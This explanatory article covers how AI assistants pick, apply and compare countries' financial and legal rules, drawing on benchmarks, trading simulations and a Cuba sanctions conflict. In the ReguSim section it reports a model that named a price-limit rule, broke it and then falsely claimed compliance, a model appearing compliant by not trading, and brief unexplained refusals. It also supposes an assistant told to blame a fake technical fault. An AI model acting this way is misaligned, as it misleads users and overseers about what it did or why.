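Telling the models to give one answer roughly tripled the share of English answers that relied on American rules. It also almost eliminated comparisons between countries, which had been common in English answers. It barely changed the share of Chinese answers that relied on Chinese rules, which was already about half. An instruction to be helpful and concise had much less effect. Among the American models, 37.1% of answers settled on a single country with no instruction, 38.3% with the instruction to be helpful and concise, and 75.6% with the instruction to give one answer.

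An operator might write "give one clear answer" into a system prompt to stop a model from rambling. None of the three conditions included any information about the user's country, so this instruction made the models pick a country without giving them any better reason to choose it. It also removed the comparisons that would have shown a user that the country mattered.

The language of the question affected which country's rules the models used far more than the nationality of the developer did. When the American models received Chinese input, they relied on American rules in fewer than 1% of answers. Chinese input made Chinese rules more likely, and English input made American rules more likely, in all seven models under all three conditions. The size of the effect is less certain because only seven models were tested. When the prompt demanded one answer, Chinese input raised the American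 models' use of Chinese rules by 58 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 20 to 85.

The woman in Singapore writes in Mandarin. If her assistant followed the same pattern, it could well apply the rules of mainland China, where she has no residence, citizenship or account.

The study can't show why this happens. The cause could be the models' training text, the human feedback that shaped their answers, the wording of the translations or hidden instructions that a company adds for particular regions. The study covers only two languages, and its bare phrases are unlike most real questions, which often contain other clues and allow for follow-up. Only one of the 60 phrases, "Financial consumer protection framework", is about how financial firms treat customers, though several concern tax. The percentages therefore describe how these models handled law and administration in general, not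 how often a model would give someone the wrong country's leverage limit.

Ceron and colleagues collected 3,077 information-seeking queries in English from people's conversations with chatbots, 888 of them on economic or financial matters. An AI judge checked whether answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite defaulted to American laws, institutions or norms when the query gave no sign of a country. They did so in 9.13% of cases without web search and 13.13% with it. These rates cannot be compared with Wang and Suresh's figures, because many everyday queries, such as one about foods high in protein, have the same answer everywhere.

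Web search evidently doesn't solve the problem by itself, since it significantly improved only one of the three models, Gemini. A search for "CFD leverage limit" will return some country's limit, and a model that gives that limit as the answer assumes, without evidence, that the user is in that country.

### Whether to ask, assume or compare

Often an assistant doesn't need to know the user's country. *INCLUDE-2.0*, a 2026 test of multilingual knowledge, classifies a question as dependent on the region if people could ask it in several places and get different correct answers because local rules differ. By this check, an assistant needs the country to answer "How much margin must I put down?" but not "What is margin?" Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Legal Assistant*, describe a system that has every user select a location before it answers, whatever the question. That makes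 sense for a service that handles only legal questions, but a general-purpose assistant that did the same would ask for a location even when the user wanted a recipe.

When the answer depends on the user's country, the assistant can ask which country it is, answer for one country and name it, or compare several. One way to choose is to estimate each option's expected loss by multiplying the severity of each possible problem by its probability and adding the results.

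Suppose the assistant knows that the woman lives in London and is visiting Singapore, but not where her account is. It estimates a 60% chance that her broker is British, 30% that it is Singaporean and 10% that it is American. Answering a question costs her $1 in time and annoyance, reading a comparison of the three countries costs her 50 cents, and relying on the wrong country's rule costs her L dollars. These figures are invented to illustrate the calculation.

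An answer for Britain will be wrong 40% of the time. If it opens by stating that it assumes a British account, suppose she notices the mistake in half of those cases, so that she relies on the wrong rule 20% of the time. With a comparison, she picks the wrong country 5% of the time. If the assistant asks, she gives a mistaken or ambiguous reply 2% of the time. The expected costs are then:

- Answer for Britain and say so: 0.20 × L
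- Compare the three countries: $0.50 + 0.05 × L
- Ask where the account is: $1 + 0.02 × L

| Request | L | Answer for Britain | Compare | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How does leverage work in a CFD?" | $1 | **$0.20** | $0.55 | $1.02 |
| "How much could I lose?" | $10 | $2.00 | **$1.00** | $1.20 |
| "Place the trade." | $500 | $100.00 | $25.50 | **$11.00** |

If an assistant explains leverage in general terms, it might use a British margin figure, and it would matter little if the user's broker used a different one. A user asking how much she could lose is still planning and has time to discover a mistake. A mistake matters more when she is placing a trade. On the 2,000-share position described earlier, a customer who wrongly believed that the British loss limit covered her could lose $3,200 more than she expected, though $500 is a more reasonable estimate of the average extra loss because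 companies rarely collapse overnight.

With these figures, answering for Britain is cheapest when L is below about $3.30, comparing when L is between that and about $16.70, and asking when L is higher. For the trade, $10 of the $11 expected cost of asking comes from the small chance that her reply is wrong, so the assistant should also check the account documents for the name of the company that holds her account. If this costs another dollar and reduces the chance of error to 0.1%, the expected cost falls to $2.50.

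Better evidence also affects whether the assistant should ask. If a customer record raises the probability of a British account to 95%, the cost of answering for Britain falls to 25 cents for the question about losses, so neither asking for the user's country nor giving a comparison is worthwhile. For the trade, it falls to $12.50, which is still more than the cost of asking.

A less likely country can be the safer one to assume, because some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose that wrongly telling a customer with a Singapore account that her loss stops at $800 costs $10, while wrongly telling a British customer that she could lose $4,000 costs only $2. Ignoring the American possibility and the chance that she notices the error, the British answer has an expected cost of $3 (30% of $10) and the Singapore answer $1.20 (60% of $2), so Singapore is the safer assumption even though Britain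 is more likely.

The calculation follows a standard result in decision theory. *CATWAY* (2026), a paper on robots that follow spoken or written instructions, proves that asking is optimal only if the reply's expected benefit to the decision outweighs the burden of asking. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) likewise recommends asking only when the reply would change the result. The assistant therefore has no reason to ask about the woman's passport when she only wants to know her loss limit.

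People seem to weigh similar considerations, though more crudely. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) models the choice between acting and asking with expected regret, the average loss from acting now instead of with full information. In one experiment, 125 participants imagined situations such as being a bartender who is asked "What drinks do you have?" When they didn't know what the customer wanted, they tended to list everything if there were four options and to ask if there were eight. The same reasoning favours comparing countries when only Britain, Singapore and the US are plausible, and asking when the user could be anywhere.

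In another experiment, about 120 people rated how likely they would be to ask before carrying out an unclear request. Uncertainty raised the rating by about 20 points out of 100, but going from two possible actions to three raised it no further. The rating rose by only four or five points when a mistake would be more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door.

OpenAI gives its models similar guidance in the Model Spec, a public document on how they should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asks the assistant to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and gives a financial transaction as an example of a mistake that can't be undone. The assistant should look for the missing fact in the context or in trusted sources before it asks the user. If someone wants to know about popular colleges in Rochester, it should assume Rochester,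 New York, and say so. If someone asks who is on the roster of the Giants, the name of several sports teams, it should ask which team unless it already has a clue. An assistant can likewise assume a country and say so when it answers a general question about leverage, but it should be at least as careful with an order to trade as with the Giants question.

### Whether models ask when they should

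Older models almost never asked users to clarify ambiguous questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten of these models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 trivia questions. More than half the questions were ambiguous, some because they didn't specify a country, such as one about when a television series would start. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they simply had to answer, none asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions. They asked even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages, which is a concern for any assistant that relies on retrieval.

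Newer models can ask useful questions, but they differ in how many they ask. In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had models talk with a simulated user whose request was ambiguous. Models earned one point for identifying the intended meaning and lost points for long conversations and unhelpful questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the right meaning 84% of the time, after an average of 1.4 turns of questions. K2-Think V2 succeeded 74% of the time but took 4.1 turns, and it was so wordy that its average score was about minus four. A related model, K2-V2, asked almost no questions and was right only 39% of the time.

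*LHAW* (2026) gave agents long tasks with details missing. GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked any. The Gemini models were more likely to ask too little, and did so in 31% of such trials.

Telling a model the cost of asking a question may not help it decide when to ask. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) tested six models on whether a robot should act or ask a person for help, and none of them adjusted when the stated cost of asking changed. One Qwen model always asked, while a Cosmos model asked between 11% and 89% of the time depending on the prompt's wording. An operator that needs to confirm the user's country before a trade would therefore be safer using software to block the order until the user confirms the country than relying on the model to judge when to ask.

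Training a model to ask clarifying questions looks more promising than instructing it to. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models prompted to clarify either asked about every query or asked vague questions that didn't recover the missing fact. They instead trained a model with two rewards, one based on how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer and one that favoured asking when a query really was ambiguous. This model beat the strongest competing method on three benchmarks.

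The wording of a question matters too. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask relevant questions that users could answer about programming tasks. It matched GPT-5's success rate with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. In the CFD example, "Which company is your account with?" is probably better than "Which jurisdiction's conduct rules govern your account?", because the woman is much more likely to know the answer.

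### The cost to users

Wang and Suresh recommend that an assistant ask for a missing location or state which country its answer covers. They acknowledge that frequent questions burden users, especially newcomers who don't know the local terms. Long comparisons are also harder to read. But lawyers who reviewed chatbots' legal advice for *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) criticised the chatbots for answering without understanding the user's situation and objectives.

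Clarifying questions may make people read the assistant's response less carefully, which may be a bigger problem than the effort of answering. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a car. Half of them answered two clarifying questions before the assistant made its recommendations. This group said the questions took little effort, felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each response, compared with 81 seconds for the group without questions, and accepted 52% of the faulty responses unchanged, compared with 39%. They were most likely to accept a faulty response when the fault was in a part of the decision that a question had covered.

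If the same is true of financial questions, a user who has just told an assistant where her account is might be less likely to notice if it then gives the wrong country's margin. At these acceptance rates, asking reduces the number of mistakes people accept only if it cuts the assistant's errors by more than a quarter. Asking about the country could easily do that if the assistant would otherwise guess and be wrong 40% of the time. But asking could do harm if the assistant was already nearly certain of the country and was more likely to get the rule itself wrong.

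Users also have to notice the assistant's questions. In one of the user studies in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), an assistant placed its questions inside long answers, and only one of ten participants answered them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and others didn't think they were necessary. If an assistant writes six paragraphs on CFDs and then asks about the account, the user may never reply, and may have acted on the first paragraph before reaching the question.

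Collecting location automatically saves users from being asked for it but reduces their privacy. Companies can limit the loss of privacy by passing on less detail. According to Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, when someone uses ChatGPT through Apple's software, Apple hides their IP address and gives OpenAI only a general location, for purposes such as preventing fraud and complying with the law. DuckDuckGo lets Duck.ai users share their approximate city with the companies whose models it offers, but the setting is off by default and never shares the IP address.

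For most financial rules the country is enough, or the state in a federal country such as the US. Precise coordinates would reveal more about the user without improving the answer, and they can't replace asking about the user's residence or account. Asking also carries a privacy risk. The lawyers in the chatbot audit warned that sensitive facts people give a chatbot may fall outside the legal protections that cover a conversation with a lawyer. An assistant can limit this risk by asking only for the fact that the rule depends on.

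## Whether models apply the right country's rule once they know it

Suppose the woman in Singapore replies that her account is with a British broker. The assistant now has the fact it needed, but it can still go wrong in three ways. It may not know about the British limit on losses. It may know about the limit but attribute it to Singapore when comparing the two countries. Or it may explain the British margin requirement correctly and then submit an order that breaks it. Researchers have tested models for all three errors, though mostly with laws outside finance.

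### Knowing one country's rule

The best models answer multiple-choice questions about a single named country almost perfectly. *CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) contains 385 sets of facts that name no country, and gives the legal result of each in China, California and Germany. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China the contract may depend on a guardian's approval, in California the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a legal representative's consent. The test's 6,149 questions are of three types and cover 55 issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law, but not financial regulation.

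The simplest type of question names one country, and the model picks the legal conclusion. GPT-5.6 scored 99.6%, Claude Opus 4.8 98.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 100%. Some other models did much better on one country's law than another's. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96.1% on Chinese law but 72.7% on German law, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 94.8% on Chinese law and 57.1% on German law.

The way Yang and colleagues selected their questions probably raised the top scores. Before legal reviewers saw the questions, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro answered each one, and a question passed only if all three agreed on the answer and cited suitable sources. This would have removed many questions that such models or their successors find difficult.

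Tests with open questions about money give worse results. In late 2025 the British consumer group Which? asked chatbots how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an Individual Savings Account (ISA). The question identified the country, but ChatGPT and Copilot both gave advice without pointing out that the allowance is only £20,000. They may have had the right figure and still accepted the user's wrong one. Either way, Which?'s *Can you trust AI?* warns that ChatGPT's advice could have led someone to break the tax authority's rules. In a later check, Which?'s *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?*, ChatGPT gave the UK's old £85,000 limit for protected bank deposits, although it had already risen to £120,000.

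A larger British test came out in September 2026. Saturn, a financial technology firm with a commercial interest in the subject, put 121 questions to 18 models. Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) describes 57% of the answers as wrong. Chen's *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time* (2026) calls the same 57% incorrect or incomplete, and gives 88% for complex questions. Some errors were serious, such as a pension answer from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, that could have led to a £17,500 tax charge. Because the 57% includes incomplete answers, it doesn't measure how often the models misstated a British rule.

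These results are compatible with near-perfect scores on CrossLex, because a multiple-choice question includes the right answer among its options. Someone asking about her pension may not mention the rule that matters, so the model has to bring it up.

### Keeping several countries' rules apart

When an assistant compares countries, it has to state several rules and match each one to the right country. The other two types of CrossLex question test this. In one, every option gives a conclusion for each of the three countries, and the model picks the correct combination. In the other, the model matches each country to a conclusion from a pool.

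The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last three columns break down the matching questions by country.

| Model | One country | Pick the combination | Match all three | China | California | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 | 91.8 | 95.3 | 95.5 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 | 47.6 | 46.6 | 50.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 99.1 | 40.5 | 45.3 | 42.4 | 45.3 |
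| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 | 42.4 | 77.8 | 66.0 |

A model that has learned only one or two of the three countries' rules can often pick the right combination by eliminating the other options. Qwen3-8B picked the right combination 89.2% of the time, but its single-country scores suggest it would have been right only about half the time if it had needed to know all three rules separately.

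Yang and colleagues call the drop on matching questions a "binding gap": models recognise plausible conclusions but assign them to the wrong countries. Llama's results fit this well. It was right about China 94.8% of the time when asked only about China, but only 42.4% of the time when it had to match conclusions to three countries.

The results for GPT-5.6 and Gemini look different. A model that swaps two countries' conclusions still gets the third country right, so its score for each country should be well above its score for all three together. GPT-5.6's scores for individual countries are only three to seven points above its score for all three.

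If all four matching scores cover the same questions, GPT-5.6 got every country wrong on between 42% and 49% of them, compared with 48% to 54% for Gemini and at most about 2% for Claude. GPT-5.6's country scores add up to 144.9. Questions with all three countries right account for 3 × 43.7 = 131.1 of that, which leaves 13.8 for questions with one or two right. Those partly correct questions therefore make up between 6.9% and 13.8% of the total. Subtracting them and the 43.7% with all three right leaves the 42% to 49% with none right.

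Ordinary confusion is unlikely to explain why a model that can almost always state each country's rule so often gets all three countries wrong at once. A formatting problem is more likely. For example, if the scoring software couldn't read an answer, it would probably mark all three countries wrong. The model could also get all three wrong by shifting every conclusion along by one country, but not by swapping only two.

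The selection process also suggests a formatting problem. Matching questions passed only if GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed on the answers, so their immediate successors seem unlikely to fail more than half of them for lack of legal understanding. Counting the unreadable answers and the exact swaps in the raw output could settle the matter. Until then, 43.7% is weak evidence that GPT-5.6 mixes up countries.

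By the same arithmetic, Claude chose a wrong conclusion for exactly one of the three countries in at least two-thirds of the questions it failed. A swap would make two countries wrong, so most of Claude's errors were not swaps either.

Citations were poor even when the conclusions were right. Yang and colleagues scored them with F1, which is high only if a model cites most of the relevant sources and few irrelevant ones. On single-country questions, Claude scored 60.6%, GPT-5.6 60.0% and Gemini 46.1%. On matching questions, Claude fell to 51.5%, Gemini to 24.4% and GPT-5.6 to 18.7%. A formatting problem could have lowered some of the matching scores too, but it wouldn't explain the weak citations on single-country questions. A customer who looked up the cited law to check an answer would often find that a source was missing or irrelevant.

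Yang and colleagues built a retrieval system that identified the country and then searched only that country's legal texts. It helped models choose the right answer in some settings, but brought only limited gains on a measure that combined correct answers with correct citations. Fine-tuning small models on the CrossLex training questions substantially improved their citations.

An operator could avoid some of the matching problem by asking the model about each country separately and having ordinary software label the answers and place them side by side. For the woman in Singapore, this would take three model calls instead of one, but each call would contain the kind of question that leading models answer best.

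### Acting on the rule

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow market rules when they trade. Each model started with $100,000 in a simulated account and made three decisions a day for ten days. The simulator gave it the rules, then checked every order and blocked any that broke them. To test whether models respected limits on daily price movements, the simulator raised the price by about 15% on the fourth day and lowered it by about 15% on the seventh.

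Luo and colleagues used five rulebooks, and the results below cover all of them. The simplified mainland Chinese rulebook banned short selling (borrowing shares to sell them), trading more than 10% above or below the previous day's closing price, and reselling shares on the day they were bought. The US and Hong Kong versions had none of these restrictions but capped leverage. The researchers invented the other two rulebooks, one lax and one strict.

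| Model | Orders rejected | Orders breaking a market rule | Sessions with no orders | Orders rejected when told to trade aggressively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.9% | 8.0% | 42.5% | 14.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11.5% | 11.5% | 10.7% | 13.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.9% | 11.8% | 17.2% | 28.8% |

The simulator also rejected orders for ordinary reasons, such as a lack of cash, so the first column can be higher than the second. Kimi finished only 77% of its sessions, which makes its figures less certain.

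Much of Astra's apparent lead in compliance comes from placing no orders. A session with no orders counts as a rejection rate of zero, and Astra placed none in 85% of the sessions in which it was instructed to be conservative. When instructed to trade aggressively, all three models placed orders in every completed session, and Claude's rejection rate was slightly lower than Astra's. Staying out of the market can be a good way to preserve capital, but it doesn't show that a model can follow a trading rule.

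Some rejections were also not the model's fault, because the standard prompt left out the numerical leverage cap and how many shares the model had bought that day. Adding this information barely changed the average rejection rate for Astra or Claude, but there were too few sessions to rule out a real effect.

In one session, DeepSeek V4 Pro, an older model, mentioned the rule it was about to break. It was trading under the Chinese rules and held 900 shares. The price was $118.10, up from a previous close of $102.30, so the 10% limit allowed trades only up to $112.53. The model wrote that the stock had risen 15.4%, "far exceeding the 10% daily band". It then tried to sell all 900 shares at $118.10 and stated that the order complied with every rule. The simulator blocked it. (The order also broke the resale rule, because the model had bought 100 of the shares that day, but the prompt didn't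 show this.)

The example is a little artificial, because in a real market with a 10% limit the share couldn't have traded at $118.10. The only correct choice was to wait. A model might reasonably have taken the displayed price as a sign that trading was open, but its statement that the order complied was still wrong.

DeepSeek's explanations were a poor guide to its behaviour in general. With the rules in its prompt, it used words such as "comply", "rule" or "limit" in 89% of its decisions, and 10.0% of its orders broke a market rule. When Luo and colleagues removed the rules, it still used such words in 84% of its decisions, but the share of its orders that broke a market rule rose to 21.7%.

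Luo and colleagues break down the results by market for only two older models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Under the Chinese rules, an average of 18% of DeepSeek's orders and 15% of Gemini's broke a market rule. Neither model broke any under the US and Hong Kong rules, but zero was the only possible score there because the simplified rulebooks contained none of the restrictions that this measure counts as market rules. The difference therefore doesn't show that the models understood American law better.

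The overall rejection rate doesn't help much in telling whether models apply the wrong country's rule. DeepSeek had its lowest rate in China (18%, compared with 25% in the US), while Gemini had its highest there (15%, compared with 1%). The US and Hong Kong rulebooks also had identical restrictions, so confusing the two would not have caused extra mistakes. ReguSim is good evidence that models sometimes break a rule they have been given, but not that they apply one country's rule in another.

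Giving a model the text of the law doesn't always make it more likely to comply. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 600 ordinary requests from users at organisations in the EU. The models could carry out each request legally or illegally. Qwen3 14B acted legally least often, at 38.1% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash most often, at 55.3%. Adding the relevant EU law to Gemini's system prompt, with an instruction to comply, made a negligible difference.

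The requests concerned areas such as data protection, copyright and consumer protection, not finance, and all seven models are now old. Lichkovski and colleagues also excluded trials in which a model didn't use the necessary tool, which left only about 30% of trials in the worst category. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to current models. One possible reason rules helped in ReguSim but not here is that a 10% price limit gives the model a number to check, whereas the model first has to interpret a passage of EU law.

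A model can look compliant by refusing to act, just as it can by placing no orders. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses 5,747 requests for help with illegal acts, which the researchers wrote based on Chinese and American court cases. Llama 3.1 avoided helping with more than 80% of the requests from each country. But it correctly identified the legal problem in only 0.1% of the Chinese cases and 3.4% of the American ones, because it mostly refused briefly without explaining why.

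Other models showed no consistent difference between the countries. Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided helping with 82% of the Chinese requests and 67% of the American ones, and Qwen3 8B with 72% and 50%. But o3-mini avoided helping with 60% of the Chinese requests and 71% of the American ones, and GPT-4o with 57% of each. The two sets of requests came from different crimes, so these gaps may reflect the cases rather than the countries. CrossLex avoids this problem by keeping the facts the same.

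### Catching a breach

Models did better at checking another model's orders than at following the same rules themselves. Luo and colleagues took 256 orders that DeepSeek V4 Pro had placed, half of which the simulator had rejected. They gave four models the rules, the exact state of the account and the order, and asked whether the simulator should accept it. None of the four approved an order that broke the price limit or the resale rule. All their mistaken approvals involved a lack of cash or shares, or too much leverage.

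Showing the trader's explanation to the checker could make the checker less reliable. Claude Fable wrongly approved 6% of the bad orders when it saw only the facts, and 15% when it also saw DeepSeek's reasons for placing them. Telling it to check each figure reduced this to 2%. The other three models showed no clear effect. For a simple numerical rule, ordinary software is a better choice than either model, since the simulator caught every breach by calculation.

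Recognising market manipulation was harder. The four models reached F1 scores of 61% to 71% when asked whether a marked trade belonged to a manipulative pattern, while a simple statistical classifier that Luo and colleagues had trained on 900 labelled examples reached 89%. Because the definitions of manipulation were the same in every market, this part of the study doesn't test whether models can tell countries' rules apart.

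Models also do well when they only have to label a described case as permitted or prohibited. *OmniCompliance-100K* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) contains 106,009 cases under 12,985 rules. On EU rules about money laundering, cross-border payments, electronic money and cryptoassets, leading models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 95% to 97%. This is the strongest result on real financial law in any of these studies, but the task may have been easy. An AI search agent found each case and its outcome and wrote the summary, so the wording may hint at the answer. A very small model, Qwen2.5-3B, averaged 88.6% across the whole dataset and beat Grok-4.1, the much larger model that powered the search agent. Models also didn't have to choose between countries in this test.

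Guard models, which check requests or answers against a policy, did badly. Llama Guard 3 scored 28%, about what a program would score by labelling every case in the dataset as permitted. Its developers trained it to recognise harmful content, and a breach of electronic money rules may not look harmful. A broker therefore can't assume an off-the-shelf guard model will catch breaches of financial rules.

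Scores fall when the model has to notice the legal problem itself. *EADC* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 4,435 questions with hidden legal risks, based on Chinese and EU laws about AI and data. Answers earned up to 60 points for including required content and up to 40 for avoiding prohibited content. GPT-5.5 scored 79.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.9, while three legal experts averaged 72.8 on a small sample. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.0, only nine points above the 40 that a blank answer would receive for containing nothing prohibited.

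The same difficulty could explain the failure on the ISA question. A model asked whether £25,000 is above the allowance only needs to compare two numbers. In the Which? test, the user asked how to invest the money, so the chatbot first had to notice that the amount was wrong.

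## What to do when two countries' rules differ or collide

When two countries' rules apply to the same request, one action often satisfies both. If a British margin rule and a looser Singapore one both applied to the 2,000-share CFD, a customer who put down the British minimum of $800 would comply with both.

Two countries' rules can differ without conflicting, as long as both permit at least one of the actions available to the assistant. If they have no such action in common, the rules conflict, and obeying one country's rule means breaking the other's.

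True conflicts are uncommon because most financial rules restrict what a firm may do, and a firm can usually comply with all of them by doing nothing. A conflict needs at least one rule that requires an action or forbids a refusal. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), where London reinsurers accused of breaking American competition law argued that British law allowed their conduct. The court found no true conflict because British law didn't require that conduct, so the reinsurers could have obeyed both countries' laws by avoiding it.

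### Finding a conflict with logic

Software can search for an action that satisfies every rule. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a set of logical and numerical conditions and either finds values that meet all of them or proves that none exist. Given the two margin rules, it would return a figure such as $800. If one rule required a payment and another prohibited it, the solver would report that the conditions can't all be met and could list the ones that conflict.

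*Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (Hsia, Yu and Jiang, 2026) combined a language model with a solver called Z3 to analyse 87 cases in which Taiwan's financial regulator had taken action against firms. The model translated the statutes and the facts of each case into conditions. The solver checked that the statutes were consistent with one another, then tested whether the firm could have escaped a penalty on those facts. If the firm couldn't, the solver looked for the smallest change to the facts that would make it compliant.

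In one case, an insurer's capital was about 111% of its risk capital, well below the 200% needed to avoid special measures. The insurer had submitted an improvement plan but had not carried it out. The smallest fix the solver found was to carry out the plan.

That fix may not have been enough. Hsia and colleagues encoded the law so that an insurer with so little capital must also remove a responsible person and get an approval concerning its assets. The published facts included neither step, and the system lets the solver choose a value for any fact missing from a case. The solver could therefore treat both steps as done.

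The model's translations were correct in 86.2% of cases, and the researchers had the others corrected before further tests. They then compared the solver with the model working alone on 63 cases that had a lawful fix and 24 that they had made impossible to fix by adding a contradiction. The model alone was right a third of the time. It recognised 16 of the 24 impossible cases but wrongly declared 50 of the 63 fixable ones impossible. The solver scored 100%, but it was graded against its own output and worked from the corrected translations, so the whole system would do worse on new cases.

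The study covers only Taiwanese law. To find conflicts between countries, a developer would load both rulebooks into one solver and label each condition with its country. The model's errors still matter for cross-border use, because an assistant that refused whenever it thought two rules conflicted would turn away many customers it could lawfully serve.

Models seem better at the simpler task of comparing two rules. In *RegDivergence-101*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on medicines, where a company may have to satisfy both the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency. They labelled 101 pairs of requirements as agreement, divergence or silence, the last meaning that one regulator didn't address the point. Claude Haiku 4.5, a 2025 model, labelled 84% of the pairs correctly, compared with 54% for a program that mainly compared words and numbers. Claude's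 F1 score was 91% for agreement, 81% for divergence and 78% for silence, though the silence score is imprecise because it rests on only 21 pairs.

Haiku did worse, at 67%, when it first reduced each requirement to a structured summary. For example, the American regulator recommends following gene therapy patients for 15 years, while the European one sets the period case by case. The summaries recorded both as recommendations, so the system labelled them as agreeing.

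Even the correct label, "diverge", wouldn't show that these two rules conflict, since a company that followed its patients for 15 years could probably satisfy both regulators. Wu and colleagues use the label for differences in thresholds and strength of wording as well as for incompatible requirements. An assistant would therefore need to check separately whether any action satisfies both rules. It would also have to find the matching rules itself, whereas Wu and colleagues gave Haiku pairs already on the same topic. When a rule doesn't mention something, the assistant would need to check the regulator's more general rules too. A regulator's CFD rules might not mention AI agents, but its general rules on arranging deals would still cover them.

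### A payment to Cuba

Sanctions produce some of the clearest true conflicts in finance. Suppose a tobacconist in Hamburg asks her bank's assistant to pay €5,000 to a cigar exporter in Havana. German and EU law allow the purchase. Her bank is a German company, but an American bank owns it.

American law reaches this bank because of its owner. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *Trump Administration Begins to Implement New Cuba Secondary Sanctions Regime* (2026), the US embargo broadly prohibits American companies and their foreign subsidiaries from dealing with Cuba. Until this autumn, an exception might have covered the tobacconist. Banks under US jurisdiction could process a transfer that began and ended abroad if neither the sender nor the recipient was under US jurisdiction. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers American sanctions, removed that permission on 30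 September. OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that these banks may now reject such transfers but not process them. So the payment may have been lawful under American law on 29 September and unlawful two days later.

EU law forbids the bank to refuse on that ground. The EU adopted its blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya (case note, *Interpreting an unsatisfactory EU Blocking Statute*). Article 5 prohibits people and companies from complying, "actively or by deliberate omission", with the foreign laws listed in an annex. The annex includes the Cuban Assets Control Regulations, the main rules of the embargo (Baker McKenzie, *President Trump Signs New Executive Order Imposing US Secondary Sanctions Targeting Cuba*). The statute covers any company incorporated in the EU, even if its owner is American. If the tobacconist's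 bank were only a branch of the American bank, it would not be separately incorporated, and the statute would probably not cover it.

| What the bank does | US embargo | EU blocking statute |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the payment without a US licence | Breach | No breach |
| Refuses because of the embargo, without EU authorisation | No breach | Breach |
| Refuses for a genuine, unrelated reason, such as lack of funds | No breach | No breach |
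| Makes the payment under a US licence | No breach | No breach |
| Refuses because of the embargo, with EU authorisation | No breach | No breach |

If the tobacconist has enough money, her paperwork is in order and the bank has no licence or authorisation, the bank's only options are to pay or to refuse because of the embargo, and either one breaks a law.

A solver would find this conflict only if its input stated that the bank had no unrelated reason to refuse. Otherwise it could assume such a reason, as it could assume the insurer's missing facts, and report that the bank can obey both laws by refusing on that ground. Squire Patton Boggs' *The 1 May 2026 Executive Order on Cuba* describes European institutions using the same solution. They formally resist American sanctions but withdraw from business anyway, citing bribery, human rights or commercial concerns.

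The leading judgment on such withdrawals is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2021). Telekom supplied phone and internet lines to the German offices of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank. On 5 November 2018 the US reimposed sanctions that covered the bank, and eleven days later Telekom cancelled all the bank's contracts. It did the same to at least four other companies with links to Iran. Telekom's parent group earned about half its turnover in the US. After a German court ordered Telekom to respect the notice periods, it gave ordinary notice without stating any reasons.

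The Court of Justice held that Article 5 applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to comply, because the threat of penalties can be enough. A company may end a contract without explaining why. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that it was complying with a listed law, the company has to prove that it wasn't. If it can't, a national court may annul the termination, unless this would affect the company disproportionately. To decide this, the court must weigh the purpose of the blocking statute against the probability and size of the company's losses.

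The rule on proof matters here because an assistant can give customers evidence of a company's motives, which the court observed they can't normally get. If the assistant tells the tobacconist "I can't send this because of US sanctions", she has that evidence in writing. A court might also see a system prompt instructing the model to reject Cuban payments, or a log of the model's reasoning. If the bank had the assistant blame a technical fault instead, the assistant would be lying to the customer and the bank would still be in breach.

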